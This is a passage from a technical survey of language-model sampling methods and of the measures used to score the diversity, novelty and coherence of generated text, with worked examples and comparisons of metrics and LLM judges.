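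Mirostat uses this feedback because text generated with fixed settings drifts in predictability. In tests with the smallest GPT-2 model, low values of k or p made text steadily more predictable until it repeated itself, which Basu and colleagues call the boredom trap. High values led to the confusion trap, in which text became steadily less predictable and lost coherence. Mirostat can go wrong in passages that ought to be predictable. A long official name, for example, contains several obvious tokens in a row, which raise the cap, so an odd word may get through right after those tokens. Mirostat also cannot make text less predictable on average than plain sampling does, because it can only remove candidate tokens.

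Each of these rules has a number to tune. Entropy Equilibrium Sampling, from *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), has only the temperature to tune. For the top k tokens, it calculates their total probability and their normalized entropy, which is the entropy of the rescaled set divided by the maximum possible for k tokens. It keeps the largest k for which the normalized entropy is at least as high as the total probability. In the four-word case, the top two words have a normalized entropy of 0.918 and a total probability of 0.75, so both stay. For the top three, the normalized entropy is 0.870 and the total probability is 0.875, so the third is cut.

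| Method and setting | What decides the cut in the four-word case | Words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | Room for 40 words | 4 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | Three words reach only 0.875 | 4 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | Threshold of 0.05 | 4 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | Threshold of 0.0009 | 4 |
| Entropy Equilibrium | 0.870 is below 0.875 at the third word | 2 |
| Top-H, α = 0.4 | 0.918 bits is above 0.7 at the second word | 1 |

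Cai and colleagues' proof that the two quantities cross only once assumes that normalized entropy never rises as tokens join the set, but it can. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it rises from 0.30 for two tokens to 0.36 for three. The error matters because their program stops at the first failure instead of searching for the largest k. If one word has a probability of 0.3 and 70 others have 0.01 each, the formula keeps 49 words, while the program stops at the second and keeps one. Distributions with one likely word and many less likely ones are common in fiction, so the program may keep far fewer words than the formula where variety matters most.

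### Whether temperature or truncation comes first

Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, three widely used programs for running models, apply the temperature before truncating, while llama.cpp truncates first. The published figures for the rainbow and battle sentences are for temperature applied first. If truncation comes first, min-p at 0.1 uses the probabilities at T = 1. In the rainbow sentence it then keeps only "light", so the temperature has no effect. In the battle sentence it keeps "was" and "lasted" instead of up to 30 words, and at T = 3 they make up 66 and 34 percent of the draws.

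In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens each rule kept when temperature was applied first. The table gives the median number kept per step over the first 2,000 tokens of texts from ten models.

| Rule | Tokens kept at T = 1 | Tokens kept at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | about 50 | about 50 |
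| Top-p, 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 |
| Top-H, α = 0.4 | 1 | 54 |
| P-less | 1 | 21 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 1 | 14 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 |

P-less keeps every token whose probability is at least the chance that two independent draws would give the same token. Top-nσ works on the logits and keeps every token within n standard deviations of the highest one. Dividing the logits by the temperature T shrinks the gaps and the standard deviation equally, so Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) also works on the logits, cutting where they drop sharply, and still chooses "Paris" as the capital of France at T = 5. Temperature does affect which tokens Top-H keeps, because its entropy limit is a fraction of the full distribution's entropy, which rises with temperature.

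To test whether the growing sets of allowed tokens cause the damage, Roush and colleagues chose the sets at T = 1 and applied the temperature afterwards. At T = 3, an LLM judge gave long texts from top-H, min-p and P-less between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 10, about the same as at T = 1. When the temperature was applied first, the scores were 1.1 to 1.2. The change helped top-p and top-k only partly or not at all, because their sets already include unlikely tokens at T = 1. The order therefore explains much of the drop in quality for the stricter rules, but the judge did not score how varied the texts were.

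The order of temperature scaling and truncation matters less at ordinary settings. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested both orders with top-p and min-p on seven models and found that accuracy differed by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.3, however, truncating first raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with top-p from 16 to 37.5 percent on a multiple-choice test. Applying a low temperature before truncation also makes it easier for top-p to lock into a repetition loop. According to *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, with top-p set to 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, a repeating token needs a probability of only 0.823, rather than 0.9, to guarantee a loop.

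### When a high temperature adds no variety

Strict truncation can cancel the effect of a high temperature entirely. In the four-word case, top-H at α = 0.4 keeps only one word at both T = 1 and T = 100, so its output is completely predictable. Even if the temperature made all four words equally likely, the entropy limit would be 0.8 bits, and keeping two equally likely words would require 1 bit. Plain sampling at T = 0.5 is more varied despite its lower temperature, with an entropy of 1.19 bits.

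A low top-p threshold can also make real stories less varied, even at a high temperature. In a survey by Nguyen and colleagues, readers rated how much the three stories in a set differed from one another, on a scale from 1 to 10. Plain sampling at T = 1 scored 7.08, while top-p at 0.1 scored 2.25 even at T = 3. A threshold of 0.1 leaves a single token whenever the most likely token has at least 10 percent of the probability. In the battle sentence, "was" still has 11.9 percent at T = 3, so only one token would remain.

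## How is diversity measured?

Asking readers to rate how much a set of stories varies is slow and expensive, so most studies compute diversity from the texts themselves. Some measures count words, while others calculate distances between texts, group texts by meaning, or check their overlap with a reference collection. These measures can give very different results for the same outputs.

### Ten metaphors about time

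Suppose a model answers "Write a metaphor about time" ten times. Eight answers compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver. The set contains three ideas, but it is clearly less varied than a set divided evenly among the three. The effective number of choices, introduced earlier with the horse race, reflects this. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is

0.8 × 0.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.922 bits

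and 2^0.922 is about 1.9. The ten answers are therefore slightly less varied than an even split between two ideas.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 answers to the same prompt from 15 models and had the language model Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1 percent compared time to a river. The labels included 11 different comparisons, but their effective number was only 1.86.

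Neither the count nor the effective number reflects how different a river is from a thief. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes variety, which is the number of categories, from balance, which is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity, which is how different the categories are from one another. The count of 3 measures only variety, while the effective number of 1.9 also reflects balance. Including disparity requires a similarity score for any two texts.

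### Word overlap

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is a ratio over the whole set of outputs:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

If the ten answers repeat only three sentences, "Time is a river", "Time is a thief" and "Time is a weaver", they contain 40 words but only six different ones, so distinct-1 is 6/40, or 0.15.

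Self-BLEU compares each output with the others. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a reference text:

self-BLEU = average over outputs of BLEU(output, other outputs)

A high value means low diversity.

A third measure looks for repetition within a text. If rep-n is the percentage of n-grams that are repeats, the score is

(1 − rep-2/100) × (1 − rep-3/100) × (1 − rep-4/100)

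A text with 10 percent repeated pairs, 5 percent repeated triples and 2 percent repeated runs of four scores 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.84. The score detects repetition loops but doesn't measure how much the outputs differ from one another. It also has little room to rise on easy tasks. When Cai and colleagues applied it to answers to commonsense questions, every sampling method scored above 93 percent at a temperature of 0.5, and higher temperatures raised the scores by almost nothing.

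Paraphrase inflates every diversity measure that counts words. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives two sets of replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies in one set differ in meaning, from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", while the other set has five ways to say "not much". The wording varies in both sets, and distinct-n fails to distinguish sets like the first from sets like the second.

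### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The most common measure of this family is the mean pairwise distance:

D = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs

Ten metaphors form 45 pairs. In 28 of these, both metaphors are rivers, and in the other 17 they express different ideas. If two rivers have a similarity of 1 and two different ideas a similarity of 0, the mean distance is 17/45, or 0.38. However, Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. With that value, the mean distance in the example falls to 17 × 0.3/45,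 or 0.11.

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out that average pairwise dissimilarity becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. In a large sample with m equally common and wholly dissimilar ideas, the average equals 1 − 1/m. Doubling the number of ideas from two to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but doubling from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.875 to 0.94.

Their alternative, the Vendi score, extends the effective number of choices to texts that are partly similar. It starts with a table of the similarities between all N outputs and divides every entry by N. The eigenvalues of this table, λ_i, are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula:

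Vendi score = 2^(−Σ λ_i log₂ λ_i)

The score for N outputs ranges from 1, when they are identical, to N, when they have nothing in common. If different ideas are treated as completely dissimilar, the eigenvalues for the ten metaphors are the shares of the three ideas (0.8, 0.1 and 0.1), so the score is again 1.9.

With a similarity of 0.7 between different ideas, the calculation takes a few more steps. Identical texts can be merged, which reduces the table to three rows. The entry for ideas i and j is their similarity multiplied by the square root of the product of their shares:

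| | River | Thief | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.8 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Thief | 0.198 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Weaver | 0.198 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

The thief and the weaver are interchangeable in the matrix, so one eigenvalue is the difference between their diagonal and off-diagonal entries, 0.1 − 0.07 = 0.03. The other two add up to 0.97 and solve x² − 0.97x + 0.0576 = 0, which gives 0.906 and 0.064. The entropy is 0.128 + 0.253 + 0.152 = 0.533 bits, and 2^0.533 is about 1.45. The value of 3 reflects variety alone, 1.9 reflects variety and balance, and 1.45 reflects all three components.

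Effective rank applies the same formula to a different table. Schaeffer and colleagues subtract the average embedding, which removes what all the answers share, and then take the eigenvalues of the remaining variation. The result is the effective number of directions in which the answers differ. It doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are, so it is 1.8 for the ten metaphors at either similarity.

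Both measures respond to wording as well as ideas. The last column of this table shows ten river metaphors that differ slightly in wording, with a similarity of 0.85 between any two. This value is realistic because the average similarity between one model's answers about time was 0.854 in Schaeffer and colleagues' data.

| Measure | Three ideas, similarity 0 | Three ideas, similarity 0.7 | Ten reworded rivers |
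|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Effective number of ideas | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Vendi score | 1.9 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| Effective rank | 1.8 | 1.8 | 9 |

Ten versions of one idea get a higher Vendi score than three ideas in fixed wording. If the eight rivers in the mixed set also varied in wording, its Vendi score would rise to 2.4, slightly above the score of the one-idea set. Effective rank is the most extreme case, because ten points at equal distances from one another always span nine directions, however small the distances are. This also happens with real data. Of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, time was the least diverse by the distance between a model's answers but the second most diverse by effective rank.

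*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of variants that give rare ideas more or less weight, based on the effective numbers ecologists use to count species. If different ideas are treated as wholly dissimilar, the ten metaphors score 3 at order 0, 1.9 at order 1 (the usual Vendi score), 1.5 at order 2, and 1.25 at order infinity, which depends only on the most common idea. The best order depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a model to produce an unusual idea occasionally should prefer a low order, while someone worried that most users get the same answer should prefer a high one.

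Su and colleagues compared 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, some simulated and some taken from Wikipedia. They increased variety, balance or disparity in five steps while holding the other two fixed, and checked whether each measure rose. Several measures outperformed mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, on all three components. Graph Entropy, which links the texts into a network and summarizes its structure, performed best overall. Studies of language models often have only ten outputs per prompt, so this ranking may not hold for them.

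### Classes of meaning

A more direct approach is to sort the outputs into classes and count them. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, define

distinct_k = number of classes among k outputs

where two outputs belong to different classes only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. Zhang and colleagues first tried existing similarity scores, including BLEU, but their verdicts diverged from human judgment. They then labeled 1,100 pairs of outputs themselves and used 1,000 of them to train a small language model as a classifier. It agreed with their labels on 79 percent of the remaining 100 pairs. With so few test pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent.

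The program takes the outputs one by one and compares each with a randomly chosen member of every existing class. It puts the output in the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. A single classifier error can therefore create an extra class or merge two. If the classifier were wrong at random on one pair in five, ten equivalent answers would form two classes on average, and ten different answers only 5.5. Zhang and colleagues report averages from 1.76 to 6.74 for 20 models, a wider range than random errors at that rate would allow, so the classifier probably makes most of its mistakes on borderline pairs.

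distinct_k ignores balance, so it gives the eight rivers, the thief and the weaver the same score as a set of four, three and three. Semantic entropy, the measure that Tan and colleagues used in their temperature experiment, takes balance into account. It adds up the model's probabilities for the texts in each class C, rescales the totals to add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

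Two texts belong to the same class if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Longer texts have lower total probabilities, so the program uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum.

For the ten metaphors, this weighting lowers the effective number from 1.9 to about 1.7 if the typical token probability is 0.6 in a river metaphor and 0.4 in the other two. The class totals are then 4.8, 0.4 and 0.4, or 86, 7 and 7 percent after rescaling. River metaphors are already common in the sample because the model assigns them high probability, so the weighting partly counts their popularity twice.

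Entailment is also hard to judge. Tan and colleagues tested six models on 55 pairs of problem-solving steps and chose the one that agreed most often with the majority of three people, which it did on 78.1 percent of pairs. The runner-up, GPT-4o, agreed on only three fewer pairs. Entailment is an awkward criterion for fiction because two stories with the same plot but different names do not entail each other. Semantic entropy may therefore separate stories that distinct_k is supposed to merge.

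### Novelty against a reference

Other measures score the novelty of a single output against a reference. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, use a simple form:

n-gram novelty = share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in the reference corpus

One measure of novelty checks whether each run of four words (n = 4) appears in the Pile, a large public collection of training text from 2020. "Time is a river" is a single run of four words and almost certainly appears there, so its novelty would be 0. But a sentence copied from a novel published in 2023 would look new. The Creativity Index, a similar measure, also counts near matches in meaning.

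The choice of reference can reverse a conclusion. Wang and colleagues note that larger models do better in studies of novelty relative to web text but worse in studies of diversity across responses. The two findings are compatible, because a large model could write a sentence that nobody has written before and then repeat it for every user.

Novelty can also be measured against a set of other answers, as an answer's average distance from them. If different ideas have a similarity of 0.7, the thief metaphor is 0.3 away from each of the other nine, so its novelty is 0.3. Each river metaphor differs from only two of the other nine, so its novelty is 2 × 0.3/9, or about 0.07. The average novelty of all ten is about 0.11, which is again the mean pairwise distance.

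A single number does not reveal what is new about a text. *GENIE* (2026) therefore scores stories separately on six features: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. For each writing prompt, a language model writes about 17 questions and assigns each to a feature. Another model answers them for the story under test and for a population of stories by 21 models, then rates how similar the answers are. The novelty of a story d on a feature f is an average over its questions q and the population stories p:

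G(d, f) = average over q and p of dissimilarity(answer of d to q, answer of p to q)

A story with an unusual setting and a familiar plot gets a high score on the first and a low score on the second.

*GENIE* tested what this and other measures detect by having a language model change one feature at a time in 100 stories. It also had the stories paraphrased without changing their content. The table gives the change in each score in standard deviations. The compression ratio compares how well a file-compression program shrinks the population with and without the story, since repeated wording compresses well.

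| Change to the story | *GENIE*, edited feature | Cosine distance | Compression ratio | Creativity Index | *NoveltyBench* classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.52 |
| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | −0.19 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
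| Style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 1.43 | 0.07 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 0.69 |

A measure of content should have high values in the first six rows, where the content changes, and a value near zero in the last, which is a paraphrase. The compression ratio and the *NoveltyBench* classifier changed more in response to a paraphrase than to any change of content. The classifier was built for short answers, so this result does not discredit it on its own benchmark, but it is a reason for caution when using distinct_k on long stories. A paraphrase changed cosine distance twice as much as a new plot did, although *GENIE* describes the measure as robust to paraphrase because the change in the raw score was small.

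*GENIE* came closest to the ideal pattern, but it had an advantage because the edits changed the six features it scores. Some edits were also extreme, such as retelling a story in the collective voice of its canned goods, so differences between ordinary stories may be harder to detect.

### Do the measures agree with people?

Tevet and Berant designed two tests that remain useful, although the models they used are long outdated. In the first, a model wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and they checked how closely each diversity measure followed the temperature. In the second, people wrote five responses with different content, then picked one and rephrased it five times. A good measure of content diversity should score the responses with different content higher than the rephrased ones. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

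| Measure | Temperature, story endings | Temperature, dialogue | Content, story endings | Content, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Embedding distance | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Distinct-n scores tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did, but distinct-n was much worse than people at recognizing varied content. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mainly changes the form of a text, and the later story experiment by Peeperkorn and colleagues is consistent with this. Showing that a diversity measure rises with temperature therefore doesn't validate it, since a measure of wording alone would also rise.

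Response quality can bias human ratings of diversity. In a pilot study, people underestimated the diversity of sets of poor responses. Tevet and Berant therefore asked raters to judge the quality of one response first, then to ignore quality when rating diversity. Raters also had difficulty with sets of more than ten responses, so human judgments are hardest to obtain when a large sample would be most informative.

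Tan and colleagues more recently compared diversity measures on 50 practical problems. Three people compared the solutions of three models in pairs and chose the model with the broader range of ideas. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the majority choice was 0.56 for semantic entropy and 0.49 for cosine similarity, which measure meaning. It was 0.37 for distinct-1, 0.35 for self-BLEU and 0.34 for distinct-2, which measure wording. This gap between the two kinds of measure matches the older result. Semantic entropy's lead over cosine similarity is less secure, because its agreement dropped to 0.48 when Tan and colleagues calculated it along five solution paths instead of one.

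*GENIE* had pairs of people rate the similarity of 3,000 pairs of answers. Their agreement was 0.59 with each other and 0.66 with the language model that the method uses to rate similarity. These results support the model's ratings, which are one step of the method, but they do not test whether readers find high-scoring stories more novel.

Cosine similarity is informative on average but unreliable for a single pair of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested it on 15 prompts, using idea labels from Claude Fable 5. A pair of answers with the same idea had higher cosine similarity than a pair with different ideas about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

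### Sample size, length and embedding

Most diversity scores depend on how many outputs the researcher collects. If a model chooses the river metaphor with probability 0.8 and the thief and the weaver with 0.1 each, the expected number of classes is 1.8 in five answers, 2.3 in ten and nearly 3 in fifty. Distinct-n falls as the sample grows. Going from ten short metaphors to twenty in the same proportions doubles the word count from 40 to 80, but there are still only six different words, so distinct-1 falls from 0.15 to 0.075. The error in the Vendi score shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the sample size N grows. Scores from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable without a correction.

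Length has a similar effect. Common words recur more often in a longer text, which lowers distinct-n even if the writing is equally inventive. A longer answer can also contain more ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 132 of the 750 answers about time offered several metaphors to choose from. Including these answers raised the effective number of comparisons from 1.86 to 6.23, so most of the apparent variety came from the answers' format. In *GENIE*, one prompting method produced stories of about 100 words, which are hard to compare with a population that averages 488.

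Similarity scores also depend on the embedding model. The average similarity between one model's answers was 0.805 with an OpenAI embedding and 0.831 with one from Google. Because the scales differ, a cutoff chosen for one embedding may not mean the same thing for the other. Measures that sort answers into classes avoid this problem but depend on how finely the labeler divides the ideas. A labeler who groups oceans and tides with rivers will find less diversity than one who separates slow rivers from fast ones.

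### Why random words score well

A program that strings random words together would score higher than any good writer on most of these measures, because its texts would differ from one another in almost every way that is measured. Forty words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 will almost certainly all be different, which gives a distinct-1 of 1, compared with 0.15 for the metaphors. Self-BLEU would be close to zero, and nearly every run of four words would be missing from the Pile. No text would entail another, so each would form its own class in the calculation of semantic entropy.

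Embedding distance is harder to predict, because an embedding model may place all nonsense in the same region. For distinct_k, the classifier's result could differ from the definition. Ten pieces of nonsense should form one class under the definition, because a user gains nothing from a second piece. But Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on ordinary model outputs, and it may well put the ten pieces in separate classes.

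Researchers handle this problem in different ways. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. *GENIE* discards stories below a minimum coherence score, because completely incoherent ones can appear highly novel. *NoveltyBench* also reports a score that combines distinctness with quality, which changes the ranking of models considerably. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the 20 models, had the most distinct answers, but most of the others beat it on the combined score.

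## How are coherence and quality measured?

Most measures of coherence correctly give random words a low score. It is harder to tell a surprising but sensible sentence from a mistake, or a consistent story from one that contradicts itself, and several common measures cannot do either.

### Likelihood and perplexity

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use the model's own probabilities as a stand-in for coherence. They had two small models answer prompts at five temperatures from 0.7 to 2.5 and averaged the log-probability of the tokens, reasoning that a more confident model writes more coherent text. The average fell sharply as temperature rose under top-p and min-p, and fell less under top-H. They took this as evidence that top-H keeps text coherent.

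The argument is partly circular, because a higher temperature lowers the average log-probability by construction. At temperature T, the program draws token i with a probability q_i proportional to p_i^β, where β = 1/T. The average log-probability of the draw changes with β as follows:

d/dβ Σ q_i log p_i = Σ q_i (log p_i)² − (Σ q_i log p_i)²

The right-hand side is a variance, so it is never negative. Raising T lowers β, which lowers the average at any given step unless all the tokens are equally likely. In the earlier four-word example, the average surprise rises from 1.75 bits at T = 1 to 1.99 bits at T = 2, as if the text had become less coherent, even though every word is a sensible continuation of "So long and thanks for".

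Comparisons between sampling methods have the same flaw. A stricter cutoff improves the score by leaving only the more probable tokens, and top-H often keeps just one. The repetition loops described earlier also score well. Perplexity is the same average in another form, so it has the same faults. Some of the measured fall is probably real, since text does break down at high temperatures, but the average cannot show how much. Scoring the text with a different model would reduce the circularity but still favor predictable writing.

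Some evidence links a model's uncertainty to incoherence. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities in long stories by two Qwen3 models. Entropy was higher in passages with contradictions than in the stories as a whole, by 12 percent for the larger model and 19 percent for the smaller one. But many contradictions involve names, dates and quantities, which are hard to predict even when the model gets them right. A fairer comparison would be with error-free passages about the same kinds of detail.

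### Topic similarity and test accuracy

Cai and colleagues report a score called semantic coherence, which is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two texts. They say these are the generated text and a reference text, although elsewhere their symbols stand for the prompt and its continuation. Either way, the score mainly measures whether the texts share a topic. A copy of the prompt would get a perfect score, and a continuation that contradicts the prompt can score higher than a coherent one that moves the story somewhere new, because it usually repeats the same names and places.

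Other experiments use accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or graduate-level science questions (GPQA). These tests show how well a model's reasoning withstands random errors, but each question has one right answer, whereas a story can continue in many acceptable ways and may be meant to depart from the obvious one.

The measured loss of quality at high temperature also depends on the test. For Llama 3.1 8B with top-p, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cut accuracy from 68 to 3 percent on GSM8K, but only from 33 to 24 percent on GPQA. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing alone gets about 25 percent and accuracy could not fall far. Cai and colleagues found that some sampling methods, including top-k, did poorly on question answering but well on open-ended text. A ranking of sampling methods based on exam questions may therefore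 not apply to fiction.

### Comparison with human writing

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares large sets of generated and human-written texts. It converts the texts to embeddings, groups these into clusters and compares how often generated and human texts fall into each one. The resulting score mixes quality with diversity, because a model loses points both for writing text unlike anything people write and for missing kinds of text that people do write.

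Suppose that human texts fall equally into four clusters. Model A writes faultless text, but only in two of them. Model B covers all four evenly, but half of its output is nonsense, which forms a fifth cluster that contains no human text. MAUVE gives both models the same score because it treats human and model text symmetrically. The half of human texts that fall in clusters A never produces lowers A's score as much as the nonsense lowers B's. MAUVE may be a reasonable overall score, but it should not serve as the quality axis on a chart of quality against diversity.

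*Kathleen Writes* (Fountzoulas, 2026) compares generated text with human text using eight surface statistics, including the share of distinct content words, the similarity between the opening and closing thirds of a passage, and how common each pair of neighboring words is. The score measures how far a model's text is from 400 human passages on these statistics, rescaled so that new human text scores 1.0. Text can fall above or below the human range, so a repetition loop scores badly on this measure, though not on likelihood.

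A model with about three million parameters, sampling from its 1,000 most probable words at T = 1.15, scored 1.002. By this measure its text was indistinguishable from human writing, but a human reader called it word salad. Every pair of neighboring words occurred in the reference corpus, but the three-word runs were nonsense. Fountzoulas added a ninth statistic, the share of three-word runs that never occur in the corpus, and the same setting's score worsened to 1.515.

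After the repair closed one gap, inserting phrases from the model's training corpus improved the score to 1.135. But a copied phrase contains only familiar three-word runs, so it helps on the new statistic whether or not the passage makes sense. Fountzoulas acknowledges that the measure covers form rather than the coherence of content. Only one reader judged the text, and it came from one very small model, but a single case is enough to show that nonsense can match human text on all eight statistics.

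### Reward models and LLM judges

Most current studies of creative writing use another model to score the texts. A reward model learns from people's choices between texts and gives each new text a score. An LLM judge scores texts using written instructions, and its scores depend heavily on those instructions. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) uses a reward model and GPT-4o to check that a method for increasing diversity does not reduce quality.

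Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o read three stories side by side and rate each from 1 to 10 for diversity, originality, narrative flow, emotional impact and imagery. Only narrative flow concerns coherence, so an average of the five ratings can hide incoherence. One set of stories, sampled with top-p at T = 2, scored 8.25 for creativity and 3.85 for narrative flow, although text this incoherent is hardly creative under the standard definition. This probably happened because the published results use "creativity" for the criterion that the instructions called "diversity" and defined as novelty and uniqueness of ideas.

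*LLM Review* (2026) has GPT-4o rate science fiction from 0 to 5 on five aspects, such as character depth and speculative logic. The scale runs from poor quality and possible plagiarism to highly creative writing of good quality, so each rating again covers both novelty and quality. The paper averages three runs, which reduces random variation but not bias. *MUSE* (2026) separates more of the components, with different results for how well a story meets the demands of its prompt, for eight aspects of craft, and for contradictions.

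LLM judges favor longer texts and their own writing, as noted earlier. They also show what *SAGE* (2026) calls position bias, in which the order of the texts affects the verdict. Researchers can reduce position bias by running each comparison in both orders. A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to remove, and it may reflect a preference for conventional prose, because a model mostly writes text it assigns high probability. If so, the judge would score unusual texts lower in a study of diversity, though *SAGE* does not test this.

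Readers may be biased toward longer stories too. In the Reddit data that Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected for *LitBench*, the longer story won in 65 percent of pairs. They removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model trained without this correction strongly favored the longer story.

LLM evaluators can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *SAGE* reports more than 94 percent agreement among LLM evaluators of literature, but evaluators with the same bias would agree too, so readers might not reach the same verdicts.

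### Do judges agree with readers?

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2024) turned the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a standard test in psychology, into 14 yes-or-no tests for stories. Ten creative writers applied them to 48 stories. Stories by professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by language models. None of the models that the researchers tried as judges correlated positively with the ten writers' judgments, but those models are now several generations old.

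*LitBench* tests judges on a larger scale, with 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts. The judge must pick the story that got more upvotes. Every story has at least 10 votes, the two vote totals in a pair differ clearly, and the winner is always the more recent story, so it did not win by being online longer. Fein and colleagues also trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs.

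For a test on new material, they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their best reward model picked the best and worst story in each group. Forty-six crowd workers then chose between those two stories. The table includes a 2026 result from *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, which compared GPT-5.1's originality choices with those of two annotators.

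| Texts | Judge | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained for the task | Reddit votes | 58 percent |
| Human stories | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reddit votes | 73 percent |
| Human stories | Best reward models | Reddit votes | 78 percent |
| New stories by GPT models | Best reward model | Crowd workers | 57 percent for its choice, 41 percent against |
| New stories by GPT models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Crowd workers | About chance |
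| Research proposals | GPT-5.1 | Two annotators | 72 percent |

The drop from 73 percent to chance matters most for studies of sampling methods, which compare stories by the same model. Such stories are probably more alike than two people's stories, so choosing between them is harder. Readers also disagreed about them, which limits how well any judge could do. The 72 percent for GPT-5.1 comes from about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could plausibly be from 60 to 83 percent.

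*LitBench* also tests taste more than coherence. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and noticed that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, while many losing ones felt dry. Some losing stories had incoherence and grammatical errors, but these did not generally distinguish them from winning ones. A judge could therefore do well on this benchmark without being good at detecting incoherence.

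The best recent evidence on coherence comes from summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how well two LLM judges and a group of crowd workers agreed with experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the judges' agreement was 0.41 to 0.99 higher than that of the crowd workers' median rating. On fluency, both groups did worse than chance. Predictors trained on the judges' internal activity reached 0.42 to 0.60 on fluency, so that activity contained information about fluency that was missing from the judges' scores. Summaries are short and can be checked against a source, so these results may not apply to fiction.

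The experts and the crowd workers disagreed so much that it is also harder to treat "human ratings" as a single standard. Readers who use the same rubric can differ too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays by students and by four language models. Every reader gave each model a higher average than the students, but the gaps ranged from 9 to 31 points. The readers agreed less on the two creativity criteria than on the total score.

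Published human ratings can also contain simpler errors. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues asked 14 doctoral students to rate stories at three temperatures. According to the printed results, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 2 under top-p sampling increased coherence from 4.78 to 7.57 and reduced creativity from 7.57 to 3.57. This contradicts the rest of the paper, and the coherence and creativity labels are probably swapped.

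### Plot holes

A more direct approach is to check whether a story contradicts itself. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, define a continuity error as a statement that the rest of the story shows to be false. If F is the set of statements that are true in the story, then φ is an error when

F without φ implies not-φ

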